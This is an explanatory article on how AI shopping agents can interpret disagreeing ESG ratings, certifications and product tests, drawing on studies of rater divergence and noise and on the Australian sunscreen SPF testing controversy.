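# How autonomous agents should act on ratings and certifications that disagree

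## What do a rating and a certificate tell an agent?

An AI shopping agent is an AI system that searches, compares and chooses or buys on a user's behalf. Much of what it can learn about a product or company comes from third parties, who are neither the seller nor the buyer, such as laboratories that test blenders, analysts who score companies on their treatment of workers, and inspectors who visit farms. These third parties mainly issue ratings and certifications. A rating is a graded score for a company or product, while a certification is a yes-or-no statement that something meets a written standard. Raters and certifiers often disagree about the same company or product, so an agent that relies on them has to decide how to act when they do.

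### Ratings, certificates and the bodies behind them

Two common kinds of rating in finance are credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and ESG ratings, which score a company's environmental, social and governance conduct or risks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) defines an ESG rating as an opinion or score based on an established methodology and a defined ranking system. It distinguishes an "ESG opinion", in which an analyst is directly involved, from an "ESG score", which a statistical or algorithmic model produces without substantial input from an analyst. The rules have applied since 2 July 2026, according to *ESG Ratings Regulation*, a notice from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA.

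The legal definition also covers both a company's exposure to environmental and social risks and its effect on the environment and on people. A clean factory on a flood plain does well on effect and badly on exposure, while a polluter in a country with lax laws may do the reverse. An agent that finds only "ESG: 7 out of 10" does not know whether the 7 measures exposure or effect.

A certificate is based on a standard, a document that sets out requirements. *Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), explains that ISO publishes standards but does not issue certificates. A company that wants a certificate has to go to an outside certifier. For a simple example, the US Department of Agriculture's *How to Become Certified Organic* lists the steps for organic food. The farm adopts organic practices, picks a certifier and sends in an application with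 a fee. The certifier reviews the application, an inspector visits, and the certifier checks the inspector's report against the rules before issuing the certificate. The review and inspection are repeated every year. Land must have gone 36 months without prohibited substances before its crops can be labeled organic.

A certificate gives an agent narrow but fairly exact information. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary of the field, gives every such statement a scope, meaning the range of objects or characteristics it covers, and allows the issuer to suspend or withdraw it. It also notes that the statement is not by itself a legal guarantee. An agent therefore needs to check that a certificate covers this product and is still in force. Even then, the answer is only yes or no, so a farm that barely passed holds the same certificate as one that far exceeds the rules.

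ISO/IEC also sorts statements by who makes them. A company's statement about itself is a "declaration", and only a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product can certify. By this definition, a consumer organisation that tests washing machines is a second party because it represents users, though in everyday usage it is a third party too. An agent should take care to distinguish a declaration from a certificate, because the two can appear side by side on a product page and look much alike.

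Ratings and certificates also differ in what their absence means. A company can receive an ESG rating without asking for one or supplying any information, as the EU definition expressly allows, but a certificate exists only if somebody applied for it. *Credence attributes* (2010), a discussion paper from the Australian regulator Consumer Affairs Victoria, observes that sellers have reason to advertise every good point, so a seller's silence can imply something bad. That inference is weaker when the certificate is expensive. Organic certification costs from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, according to the USDA. A small farm without it may have failed, may still be in the 36-month transition period, or may have decided the fee wasn't worth paying.

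Accreditation bodies check the certifiers, attesting that each is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. For this reason, the American National Standards Institute's guide *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* puts accreditation at the top of the system. BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* reports that, above these bodies, one organisation has held international authority over accreditation since 1 January 2026. That organisation took over the roles of two older ones. Accreditation is evidence about the certifier, and only indirectly about any one farm or factory.

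### Who pays whom

Borrowers pay the main credit rating agencies to rate them, but most ESG raters charge investors instead. Lovo and Olivier (2025), in *Who should pay for ESG ratings?*, cite a 2022 survey by the EU's securities regulator in which two thirds of ESG raters charged investors and one third charged the companies they rated.

The published article of the same name, by Lovo and Olivier (2026), offers a model of why. In the model, some investors care about a company's ESG performance and the rest care only about its cash flows. A rating lowers the risk that the first group faces and so raises the expected share price, which gives the company a reason to pay for one. If the rater sells to investors instead, its earnings are limited because investors who do not pay can infer part of the information from the share price. Charging the company therefore becomes more profitable once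 the company is green enough, or once enough investors care about ESG performance. This fits credit ratings, which every investor cares about and companies pay for.

In certification, the applicant pays the certifier, and the certifier pays for its own accreditation. USDA's *Becoming a Certifying Agent* quotes $175 an hour for assessing an organisation that wants to certify organic products, with an average bill of about $30,000 for the desk review and site visit of a foreign applicant. Guidance from ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian accreditation body, repeats the industry's own principle that clients who pay for certification are a potential threat to impartiality. Consumer testers tend to be funded by their readers. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, had 3.6 million print subscribers in 2017 at $30 a year and has never taken advertising, according to its chief executive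 in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Consumer Reports a Nonprofit Icon with Business Model Questions*.

Who pays for a rating also affects whether an agent can see it. Ratings that investors pay for may require a subscription. When the company pays, it decides whether to have its performance made public, at least in Lovo and Olivier's model. The scores an agent can collect for free are therefore unlikely to be a fair sample of all scores.

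### Qualities that the buyer cannot check

For many purchases, a buyer could do without any of these bodies. Consumer Affairs Victoria uses an orange to show the limits of what buyers can check themselves. A buyer can see the orange's size and colour in the shop and taste it at home, but cannot reasonably find out at either point whether it has little pesticide residue. Economists call size and colour search qualities, taste an experience quality, and low residue a credence quality or credence attribute, which the buyer cannot check even after using the product. How the maker treated its workers is also a credence quality.

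Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods to an earlier classification by the economist Phillip Nelson, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) recount in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. A typical example was car repair, where the mechanic knows better than the customer what the car needs. Dulleck et al. (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, note that the literature has used the term both for cases like the mechanic's and for qualities that are expensive to judge even after purchase. Oranges and working conditions fit the second use.

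Credence attributes cause trouble in a market because the seller knows the truth and the buyer does not. Consumer Affairs Victoria gives the example of American beef from cattle finished on grass, which costs more to produce and might sell for at least 10 per cent more than ordinary beef. If buyers suspect that ordinary beef is being sold as grass-finished, they will not pay the extra, so honest producers cannot cover their costs and the better product disappears. A certificate can prevent this if enough buyers will pay for both the costlier beef and the cost of proving what it is.

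A supplier can support a claim without certification by selling through a supermarket chain whose reputation would suffer if the claim were false, or by making a visible investment that it would lose if caught cheating. Grolleau and Caswell (2005), in *Interaction Between Food Attributes in Markets*, argue that markets for hidden qualities need some means of verification to work well, but that buyers may also rely on a quality they can check if they believe it accompanies the hidden one. An agent can use all of these clues, but it can't learn about hidden qualities from the outcome of a purchase. If it buys bland oranges, the user complains and it can choose differently next time. If it buys from a maker that cheats its workers, neither the user nor the agent will probably ever know.

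### How much a signal is worth

A signal, in the statistical sense, is any observation that bears on whether a claim is true, such as a label, a score, or a missing certificate. Its strength depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the signal is when the claim is true than when it is false. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) explains that each medical test result has its own ratio, which is how many times more likely patients with the disease are to get that result than patients without it.

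In a hypothetical example, 60 of every 100 makers that treat workers well carry a label for fair treatment, as do 20 of every 100 that do not treat workers well. The label has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3. Its absence is also evidence, with a ratio of 40/80, or 0.5.

To use the ratio, the agent starts from the odds before it saw the label and multiplies:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

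If one maker in five treats its workers well, the odds that a given maker does so are 1 to 4 before the agent sees a label. The label triples them to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent, so a labelled maker is still more likely than not to treat its workers badly. If half of all makers treated their workers well, the same label would raise the probability to 75 per cent. If bad makers were as likely as good ones to get the label, the ratio would be 1 and the agent should not change its estimate, however official the label looked. The same reasoning applies to a graded rating, except that each score has its own ratio.

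Correlation measures how closely two raters' scores rise and fall together over many cases. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the scores move in perfect step and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Two raters' scores can be highly correlated and still wrong, as when both raters copy the same flattering company report.

An agent is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the claims to which it gives a 70 per cent chance are true. Anyone can check weather forecasts this way by counting outcomes, but the truth about credence attributes seldom becomes known. An agent's calibration is therefore hard to measure on the questions where users most depend on the agent.

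### When an agent reads the score

Consumer Reports' *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce* describes two demonstration prototypes of agents that use product ratings. In the first, a user looking for a stainless steel pan gets a top-rated recommendation from the organisation's own AI adviser and taps "Buy It For Me". Once the user has enrolled a card, the agent completes the purchase without the user visiting the shop's site. In the second, a kitchen-renovation agent pays Consumer Reports a small licence fee while helping a user choose a blender, fetches the ratings and includes them in its answer. The user then decides which blender to choose.

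A shopper might check one label or one magazine's verdict, while an agent can gather a dozen scores in seconds. The extra scores help only as far as they draw on separate information and measure the same thing. If all twelve derive from one company report, the agent learns little more from them than from one.

The user may also see none of them. In the blender case, the user sees the rating before the purchase. But an agent with a standing instruction to reorder office supplies from responsible makers could read the scores, settle any conflict between them by its own rule, and pay, and the user would see only the delivery. A person who noticed that one rater strongly disagreed with the others might have stopped to ask why, but an agent reading alone would do so only if someone had designed it to.

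An agent used by many shoppers can repeat the same mistake for all of them. If 100,000 shoppers each judge a label for themselves, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of misreading it, about 10,000 will buy the wrong thing. If they all use one agent whose rule for reading the label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected number of bad purchases is the same, but the likely outcomes are zero or 100,000. If the rule is wrong, a maker that benefits from the mistake gains all 100,000 orders at once.

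### Two makers and three raters

An example with invented numbers combines these difficulties. A user asks an agent to buy from the more responsible of two makers, A and B. Three raters have scored both makers, and the agent has converted the scores to a common scale on which 0 is average and +1 is one standard deviation (roughly a typical distance) above average.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
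|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker A | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Maker B | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 | 0.5 |

Maker A averages 0.6 and maker B averages 0.5. If makers' scores follow a bell curve, A scores higher than about 73 per cent of makers and B higher than about 69 per cent, so the gap is small. Raters 1 and 2 score A higher than B, by 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, but rater 3 scores B higher by 0.7 and places A below the average maker. The raters nearly agree about B but differ widely on A.

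Among other things, the six scores don't show who paid the raters, whether they were scoring conduct or exposure to risk, or whether Raters 1 and 2 used the same company report. Responsibility is a credence attribute, so the user is unlikely to discover a mistake after buying. The agent could truthfully report that "A is rated higher", but that may not justify buying from A.

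## How far do ESG raters disagree, and why?

In the invented example, Raters 1 and 3 placed maker A 1.5 standard deviations apart. Gaps of that size occur among real ESG raters too. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six of them: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. All six supplied their indicators, which are single measures such as a company's water use, for a total of 709. Five also supplied overall ratings. KLD has only indicators of strengths and weaknesses, so the researchers made an overall rating for it by subtracting each company's weaknesses from its strengths. Each rater covered between 1,665 and 9,662 companies, and 924 had ratings from all six. The main analysis uses 2014 data on these 924 companies, as that year had the largest common sample that still included KLD.

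### How large the gaps are

The correlation between two raters' overall ratings averages 0.54. It runs from 0.38 for the pair that agrees least to 0.71 for Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG. Raters agree more on environmental scores (0.53 on average) than on social scores (0.42) or governance scores (0.30). The low governance figure is surprising because much of the relevant information, such as who sits on the board, is public.

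A similar calculation for credit ratings gives 0.99. Credit raters answer an easier question, because a borrower either defaults or doesn't. ESG raters have to decide what good conduct is before they can score it, and they work from company reports that follow competing standards.

An agent choosing between two companies needs to know how often a second rater would put them in the same order. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that two raters put a random pair of companies in the same order about 68 per cent of the time. Random ordering would match a rater's 50 per cent of the time, and two credit raters would agree about 95 per cent of the time.

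Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The six raters have an alpha of 0.55. By convention, researchers prefer a value above 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

The gaps are wide enough that raters can disagree about whether a company is a leader or just average. A company that Sustainalytics scores at +1.5 is in its top tenth, but other raters put some of these companies below average. Berg and colleagues used Sustainalytics as the benchmark because it agreed best with the other five raters, so another benchmark would have shown more disagreement.

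### Scope, measurement and weight

Raters can disagree because they cover different matters, which is called scope divergence. For example, one may count lobbying while another ignores it. Measurement divergence arises when raters measure the same matter differently. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover, and another by the number of court cases over labour issues. Weight divergence arises when raters give the same matter different weights in the total.

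To separate these sources, the researchers needed a common list of topics, because the raters organise their indicators in incompatible ways. Refinitiv had 282 indicators and Moody's ESG only 38. The researchers built 64 categories, such as water, taxes and product safety, from the 709 indicators in total, creating one whenever indicators from at least two raters described the same thing. They kept indicators that only one rater used separate. Only ten categories had indicators from all six raters, and three of the six had no indicators for taxes.

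They then averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score. Using regression, which finds the formula that best fits a set of data, they estimated how much weight each rater gives each category. For the five raters that supply an overall rating, the estimated weights reproduce between 79 per cent (MSCI) and 98 per cent (S&P Global) of the variation in that rating, so the researchers had closely approximated most of these raters' formulas.

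The last step splits the gap between two raters' scores into its sources. In a made-up example, raters P and Q score a textile company on a scale where 0 is average.

| | Water | Labour | Taxes | Lobbying | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's score | +1 | +1 | +1 | not covered | +1.0 |
| P's weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| Q's score | +1 | −1 | not covered | −1 | −0.4 |
| Q's weight | 0.3 | 0.5 | | 0.2 | |

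Each rater multiplies its scores by its weights and adds the results, and the two ratings differ by 1.4. Only P covers taxes, which add 0.2 to its rating, and only Q covers lobbying, which takes 0.2 off its rating. The difference in scope therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 1.4.

To isolate measurement divergence, the calculation uses the same weight, 0.4, for both raters in each category they share. P's shared scores then total 0.8, and Q's total 0 because its good mark for water and bad mark for labour cancel out. Since the weights are equal, this difference of 0.8 is measurement divergence. The remaining 0.2 is weight divergence, which arises because Q gives more weight than P does to labour, where Q scored the company badly.

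In the study, the common weights come from a regression fitted to both raters at once, and the shares describe all 924 companies:

share of a source = covariance(gap from that source, whole gap) ÷ variance(whole gap)

Variance measures how much the gaps vary across companies, and covariance measures how far two quantities move together. A source of divergence that tends to offset the others can have a negative share. Across the fifteen pairs of raters, measurement contributes 56 per cent of the divergence on average, scope 38 per cent and weight 6 per cent.

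MSCI has a large effect on those averages. It scores how exposed each company is to an issue, which the other five raters don't do explicitly, so scope is the largest source of disagreement in every pair that includes MSCI. In the ten pairs without MSCI, measurement accounts for an average of 67 per cent of the disagreement, scope for 23 per cent and weight for 10 per cent.

The split also depends on how the researchers drew their categories. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap, and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. A coarser list of 26 categories raised the measurement share to 60 per cent, while a different statistical method made scope as important as measurement. The firmest result is that differences in weights explain little of the disagreement.

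This is a problem for an agent, because differences in weights are the easiest to fix. An agent with access to each rater's category scores could apply its own weights and list of topics to them, as Berg and colleagues suggest investors do. But the raters would still report different values for the same category. Their correlations average only 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, and on lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG tend to reach opposite conclusions.

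Some of these disagreements are about plain facts. The raters' correlation is 0.59 on whether the same person is chief executive and chair of the board, and 0.92 on whether a company is a member of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code of business conduct. An agent can look up facts like these itself.

### The rater effect

A rater that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in the others too. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, also known as the halo effect. It means that when a rater adds up dozens of categories, fewer measurement errors cancel out than would if the errors were independent.

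The researchers tested whether a rater's general view of a company affects the scores it gives that company in each category. The company and its typical score in each category explain 47 per cent of the variation in category scores. Adding each rater's general view of each company raises this to 62 per cent, so the researchers put the rater effect at about 15 per cent of the variation.

Part of that increase would appear even without a rater effect, because the test adds several thousand adjustable numbers, one for nearly every combination of company and rater, and extra numbers improve the fit even when the data are random. With ten shared categories, six raters and 924 companies, chance alone would add roughly 5 percentage points, which leaves a still substantial 10 or so. A separate test on each rater's own scores also suggests a rater effect for most of the six. At S&P Global, for example,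 a tenth of the categories is enough to explain 75 per cent of the variation in the overall rating.

The study does not establish the cause. Raters may assign analysts to companies rather than to topics, so one person's general impression of a company affects all of its scores. S&P Global also told the researchers that some raters never give a good score on a question the company left unanswered, whatever its conduct. A company that skips questionnaires would then score badly on every topic.

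When one rater praises a company's water use, labour practices and record on corruption, an agent therefore has less evidence than it would from three independent findings. Averaging several raters' scores for each category would help, but the average may still be inaccurate because the errors follow a pattern.

### Newer data

Berg and colleagues repeated the decomposition on 2017 data, excluding KLD, and measurement was again the largest source of disagreement. Several studies from 2026 cite the decomposition without redoing it, so the exact shares may not hold for current ratings.

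Agreement looks lower in newer data. *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) reports an average correlation of only 0.36 among seven raters between 2015 and 2020. Two raters account for most of the drop. Truvalue Labs, which runs algorithms over large amounts of online information, correlates at most 0.20 with any other rater. Sustainalytics, which agreed best with the others in 2014, correlates at most 0.29 with any other in the newer data. The newer study uses Sustainalytics' ESG Risk Rating, which may not measure the same thing as a rating of conduct. The other five raters have an average correlation of 0.58 with each other, about the same as before.

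The choice of rater can also change which companies appear to be greenwashing, or presenting themselves as greener than they are. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026), in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, measured the gap between environmental disclosure and actual emissions at 200 large European companies in 2023. With a climate score from CDP, which collects companies' environmental data, companies in flagship stock indices had wider gaps. With the environmental score from LSEG, the current owner of Refinitiv's ratings, that pattern disappeared. Companies that used more renewable energy had narrower gaps under both scores, which makes that finding more trustworthy.

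### Fuller reports and rewritten scores

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019; journal version 2022) found that the more a company disclosed about its ESG conduct, the more the raters disagreed about it. The likely reason is in the title of the American Accounting Association's *Corporate ESG Disclosure Gives ESG Raters More Information to Disagree About*.

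ESG raters may disagree more about a company after it discloses more. Before a company publishes its injury rate, two raters might fill the gap with the same default value. Once the rate is public, one rater might compare it with the industry average and the other with the company's own past rates, so their scores diverge. If this is common, raters may agree about a company that discloses little only because they made the same guess, and an agent shouldn't count disagreement against a company that reports openly.

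The finding is an association, and companies that disclose a lot may differ in other ways, such as size. It also concerns how much companies report, whereas *Aggregate Confusion* recommends that regulators harmonise how companies report. Raters might still agree more if every company calculated its injury rate the same way.

Raters also change scores they have already published. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, downloaded Refinitiv's ratings for 2011 to 2017 in September 2018 and again in September 2020. In between, Refinitiv had announced a new method and applied it to past years. The median overall score was 18 per cent lower in the second download, and the top tenth of companies in the two versions overlapped by only 70 per cent. One change was that a company that reported nothing on certain measures now got 0 instead of 0.5.

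Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, Refinitiv also altered 86 per cent of its historical scores without announcing it, though by smaller amounts. The underlying data changed for only 6 per cent of companies in those six weeks, so most of the score changes came from the way Refinitiv combined the data.

The rewriting made the ratings look better at predicting returns. Companies with high environmental and social scores did not later earn significantly higher returns in the original data, but in the rewritten data a score one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra 0.94 percentage points of return a year. Berg and colleagues argue that Refinitiv had an incentive to strengthen this link, because investors pay for the ratings and want them to predict returns. They infer the motive from the pattern of changes. In January 2021, Refinitiv began offering a separate subscription to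 scores as they stood on earlier dates.

An agent that judges a rater by its record therefore needs the scores as first published. It should also check why a score has changed. *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (2026) cites Choi and colleagues (2026), who found that ESG funds picked a company more often after a purely mechanical upgrade, when the company itself had changed nothing.

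### Discard, standardise or filter

With this much disagreement, one option is to ignore ESG ratings. *The Economist* made a milder proposal in 2022, advising financial institutions to concentrate on the environment, or just on carbon emissions. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) reply in *The Signal in the Noise* that emissions data are less reliable than they look. Trucost, a major supplier, estimates about 80 per cent of its figures for companies' direct emissions and emissions from purchased energy, and about 95 per cent of its figures for the rest of the supply chain. The total emissions that Refinitiv recorded for 2011 to 2017 rose by 27 per cent between November 2019 and February 2021.

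Even an accurate emissions figure can be misleading. In one example, a small town in Oregon gets all its electricity from a hydroelectric plant that is already at full capacity. Amazon builds a data centre nearby and buys the plant's entire output, so the town has to buy coal power from the grid. Amazon can report zero emissions for the site, even though its arrival caused the extra coal use.

A second option is to make all raters use one method. Berg and colleagues object that this would keep an imperfect measure in place, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and remove the incentive to improve it. People also care about different issues, so no single set of weights would suit everyone. These arguments are stronger for scope and weight than for measurement, where raters often disagree about facts. Berg and colleagues do want companies to report those facts in a standard form.

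The third option is to treat each score as a noisy but informative signal, and *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* shows one way to do so. It models a rater's score as the company's true performance plus an error:

score = true performance + noise

Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly performance affects stock returns and uses one rater's scores as a stand-in for performance. The noise makes the effect look too small:

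estimated effect = true effect × variance of performance ÷ (variance of performance + variance of noise)

If noise varies as much as performance, the estimate is half the true effect. To correct this, the researchers first predict one rater's scores from the other raters' scores. The prediction keeps what the raters have in common and leaves out errors peculiar to the first rater. They then estimate the effect on returns from the predicted scores. Comparing the two estimates shows how noisy the rater is:

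noise share = 1 − (uncorrected effect ÷ corrected effect)

They applied this correction to 1,297 companies. It tripled the estimated effect of ISS's ratings on the next month's return, which implies that about two thirds of the variation in those ratings is noise. It doubled the effect for MSCI's ratings, which implies that about half is noise. Across all raters and time horizons, the correction multiplied the estimated effect by a median of 2.1.

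*The Signal in the Noise* put noise at more than 60 per cent of the total score. The 2024 revision of the returns paper gives 23.7 to 98.5 per cent, depending on the rater, and its median increase corresponds to roughly 52 per cent. The older figure is still a fair warning about the noisier raters but is too high for some others.

Correcting the ratings for noise changes which companies rank highest. Only about 46 per cent of the companies in MSCI's top fifth stayed there after the correction, and about the same share stayed in the bottom fifth. The results also give a reason to keep noisy raters, because scores from Truvalue Labs, the noisiest of the raters whose noise the method could estimate, helped to correct the others. In the researchers' simulations, a simple average did worse than this method because it gives noisy and precise raters equal weight.

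After the correction, companies with better ESG performance had higher returns over this period. The researchers predict a negative effect over a longer period, citing other studies that attribute such gains to rising concern about the climate and to money flowing into ESG funds.

### Does agreement show the truth?

This method treats whatever the raters have in common as true performance, which is right only if their errors are independent. Berg and colleagues call independence a strong assumption. Raters draw on the same kinds of material, including company reports, regulatory filings, news and questionnaires, and some may fill gaps in the data with the same estimates.

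The researchers could partly test the assumption, because if it holds, different groups of raters should yield the same corrected effect. When the effects differed, they dropped raters one at a time until the rest gave consistent results. In the tests on stock returns, they almost always had to drop Moody's, which agreed most with the other raters (average correlation 0.49). They never had to drop Truvalue Labs, which agreed least (average correlation 0.11).

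The researchers think the most likely explanation is that Moody's shares errors with other raters. If so, some of its agreement with them came from shared mistakes, and an agent that trusted raters according to how well they agreed with the rest would have trusted Moody's most. But the test doesn't settle the matter, because when the researchers used companies' return on equity instead of stock returns, it accepted Moody's throughout and often rejected Sustainalytics.

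The test also cannot detect an error that affects all raters equally. Suppose a company hides its use of underpaid subcontractors in its report, and every rater believes the report. Each score is then the true value plus the same undeserved bonus plus the rater's own noise. Filtering removes the noise but not the bonus. Every group of raters therefore gives the same answer, and the test doesn't detect the error.

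Stock returns are a poor check on this kind of error. If investors buy a company's shares because raters like it, the share price rises whether or not the raters are right. Profitability is less affected by this problem, and the correction also roughly doubled the estimated effects on it. But profitable companies may score better because they can afford better reports, so a link with profits doesn't prove that the raters have identified good conduct.

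Agreement among raters is good evidence that they are responding to the same thing. To find out whether they are responding to the company's conduct, an agent needs evidence that did not come through the company's own reports, such as court records or an unannounced inspection.

### What the new rules require

Since 2 July 2026, an EU regulation has required raters operating in the EU to obtain authorisation, manage conflicts of interest and publish information about their methods. Raters must disclose whether a rating covers risks to the company, the company's effects on the world, or both. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one must disclose their weights. The regulation does not prescribe a method, so raters can still reach different results.

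The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its own rules on 3 November 2026. Its earlier consultation paper, *ESG (Environmental, Social, Governance) ratings* (2025), proposed rules on transparency, governance and conflicts of interest. The FCA based these proposals on an existing voluntary code and recommendations from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. Like the EU, it did not propose a common method. According to Clifford Chance (2025), the consultation's timetable allows raters to apply for authorisation from June 2027, and the regime takes full effect on 29 June 2028. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that international raters may have to meet slightly different requirements in each jurisdiction.

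These rules should help an agent with differences in scope and weight. For example, it could learn that a "7 out of 10" measures exposure to risk, and set the score aside if the user cares about how the company treats its workers. The rules will help less with differences in measurement. An agent may learn that one rater counts staff turnover and another counts court cases, but it will still have to decide which is the better guide to working conditions.

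### Language models as raters

An agent could also skip the raters and have language models score companies' reports directly. Kokubu (2026), in *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring*, tested this in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model read the same 20 to 30 extracts for each of ten Japanese companies, then scored the company from 1 to 5 on how explicit its emissions targets were, how well it tracked progress, and how closely it followed outside standards.

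The models' marks differed little. GPT-5.5 gave the same mark as another model in 64 per cent of comparisons and differed by two points in only 2 per cent. By weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, disagreement was considerable, with values of 0.65 for outside standards, 0.36 for targets and 0.30 for tracking progress. Most marks were 4 or 5, and when marks bunch together, even one-point differences lower kappa. The models agreed better on the order of the companies, with an average rank correlation of 0.71. DeepSeek's marks were higher overall, by about 0.4 points.

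All four models read the same extracts and answered the same three questions, so their differences reflect measurement divergence rather than scope or weight. Only GPT-5.5 ran with extended reasoning, and this did not noticeably change its marks. The exact figures are uncertain because the test covered ten companies, with one run per model.

Kokubu suggests sending a company to a human reviewer when the models' marks for it differ too widely. Three of the ten companies would have crossed the proposed threshold. This would catch unclear reports but not false ones, because the models had no way to check whether a report was true. Toyota received an average of 5.00 with almost no disagreement, which shows that its report met the criteria clearly. An agent that treated the four models' marks as independent ratings would be counting Toyota's own account four times.

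## Why do product tests and labels contradict each other?

ESG raters disagree partly because there is no settled definition of good conduct. Product tests can disagree even with a written standard. One defines sunscreen's protection factor and specifies how laboratories should measure it, but eight tests of one Australian sunscreen gave results from 4 to 64. Tests and labels can also conflict without anyone making a mistake, because two bodies may apply different standards, as happened with Maine lobster, or use the same name for different qualities, as with online star ratings and laboratory scores.

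### Sunscreens: one quantity, different results

The sun protection factor (SPF) compares the doses of ultraviolet light that redden skin with and without sunscreen:

SPF = smallest dose that reddens protected skin ÷ smallest dose that reddens bare skin

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's medicines regulator, describes the standard SPF test in *Seeking feedback on improvements to the regulation of sunscreens in Australia* (2026). A laboratory spreads 2 milligrams of sunscreen per square centimetre on volunteers' backs, exposes small patches of skin to rising doses of light, and checks for redness 16 to 24 hours later. The product's SPF is the average for at least ten people. A sunscreen needs a measured SPF of 60 or more to carry the label "50+".

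In 2025 the Australian consumer group CHOICE sent 20 sunscreens labelled SPF 50 or 50+ to an outside laboratory and reported that 16 failed (*We tested the SPF claims of 20 sunscreens. 16 failed*). The TGA counts 18 failures in the same data, probably because two of the four sunscreens CHOICE passed were labelled 50+ but measured 51 and 52, above 50 but below the 60 required for that label.

Several makers replied with their own results from the same kind of test.

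| Sunscreen | Label | CHOICE's result | Maker's result | Maker's ÷ CHOICE's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra Violette Lean Screen | 50+ | 4 | 64.3 | 16 |
| Bondi Sands Zinc Mineral | 50+ | 26 | 73.6 | 2.8 |
| Woolworths Everyday | 50+ | 27 | 68.0 | 2.5 |
| Bondi Sands Fragrance Free | 50+ | 32 | 72.8 | 2.3 |
| Invisible Zinc Face + Body | 50 | 38 | 63.1 | 1.7 |

Some of these gaps could come from the choice of volunteers, because people burn at different rates. The standard accepts a ten-person test if the 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain the average is, stays within 17 per cent of the average. In *Determining the ability to differentiate results between independent sun protection factor tests*, Bacardit (2023) pooled two valid tests and calculated how far apart their averages could be before the combined 20-person test broke the same rule. The combined test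 always passes if the higher average is no more than 1.73 times the lower one, and it can pass at up to 2.10 times if the volunteers within each test barely differ.

In one of Bacardit's examples, ten volunteers have an individual SPF of 30 and ten have 60. Testing all 20 gives a valid result of 45, but a laboratory that happened to recruit only the first ten would have reported a valid 30, and one that recruited only the second ten, a valid 60. Bacardit works for a sunscreen maker, which has an interest in showing that a bad result may be due to chance, but the calculation follows from the published rule.

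By this measure, the two Invisible Zinc results are too close to distinguish under the standard. The other four gaps are larger than 2.10, so they need a different explanation, such as a faulty test or a difference between the samples.

### Eight tests of Lean Screen

Ultra Violette first rejected CHOICE's finding that its Lean Screen sunscreen, labelled SPF 50+, had an SPF of 4, saying this was impossible with 22.75 per cent zinc oxide. CHOICE then sent a different batch to a laboratory in Germany, which measured an SPF of 5. In *Lean Screen SPF 50+ Testing Results*, Ultra Violette still called a mix-up of samples "a highly probable scenario" and objected that the two blind tests used very few people.

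Ultra Violette then commissioned more tests. By August 2025 there were eight SPF results (4, 10, 21, 26, 33, 60, 61 and 64), and the company withdrew the product. The results average 35, which falls in the official "high protection" category. An agent that relied on this average would have made a serious mistake, because the TGA reported that the base formula used for Lean Screen was unlikely to have an SPF above 21.

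Many of the high results for Australian sunscreens came from one laboratory. Hui, Kopel and Carbonell (2025) reported for the broadcaster ABC, in *Princeton Consumer Research lab tested all eight sunscreens that failed SPF claims*, that at least eight of the 16 sunscreens that failed CHOICE's test had certificates from Princeton Consumer Research (PCR). In one PCR test, nine of the ten volunteers had exactly the same result. Mathias Rohr, whose institute ran CHOICE's test in Germany, had never seen such uniform results. A PCR director called them uncommon but "not inherently implausible", and a statistician who looked at the reports found no obvious sign of manipulation.

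The TGA later said it had "significant concerns" about the reliability of PCR's SPF testing. If PCR's method overestimates SPF, its certificates for eight sunscreens all share that error and shouldn't be counted as eight independent pieces of evidence.

The TGA listed 21 products made with Lean Screen's base formula, under brands that included Naked Sundays, Ethical Zinc and McoBeauty, so a shopper who distrusted Lean Screen could have switched brands and bought nearly the same sunscreen. By 17 December 2025, all 21 were off the Australian register, most because the companies had withdrawn them. The TGA inspected the manufacturer and found nothing that explained the low test results, and the products matched their registered formulas. The factory probably made the sunscreen as intended, and the certificates overstated how well it worked.

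When SPF results conflict, the TGA gives the most weight to laboratories whose accreditation explicitly covers SPF testing. It still considers PCR's results but generally gives them less weight. Ultra Violette had said it trusted PCR because the laboratory was internationally accredited. An agent should therefore check which tests a laboratory's accreditation covers.

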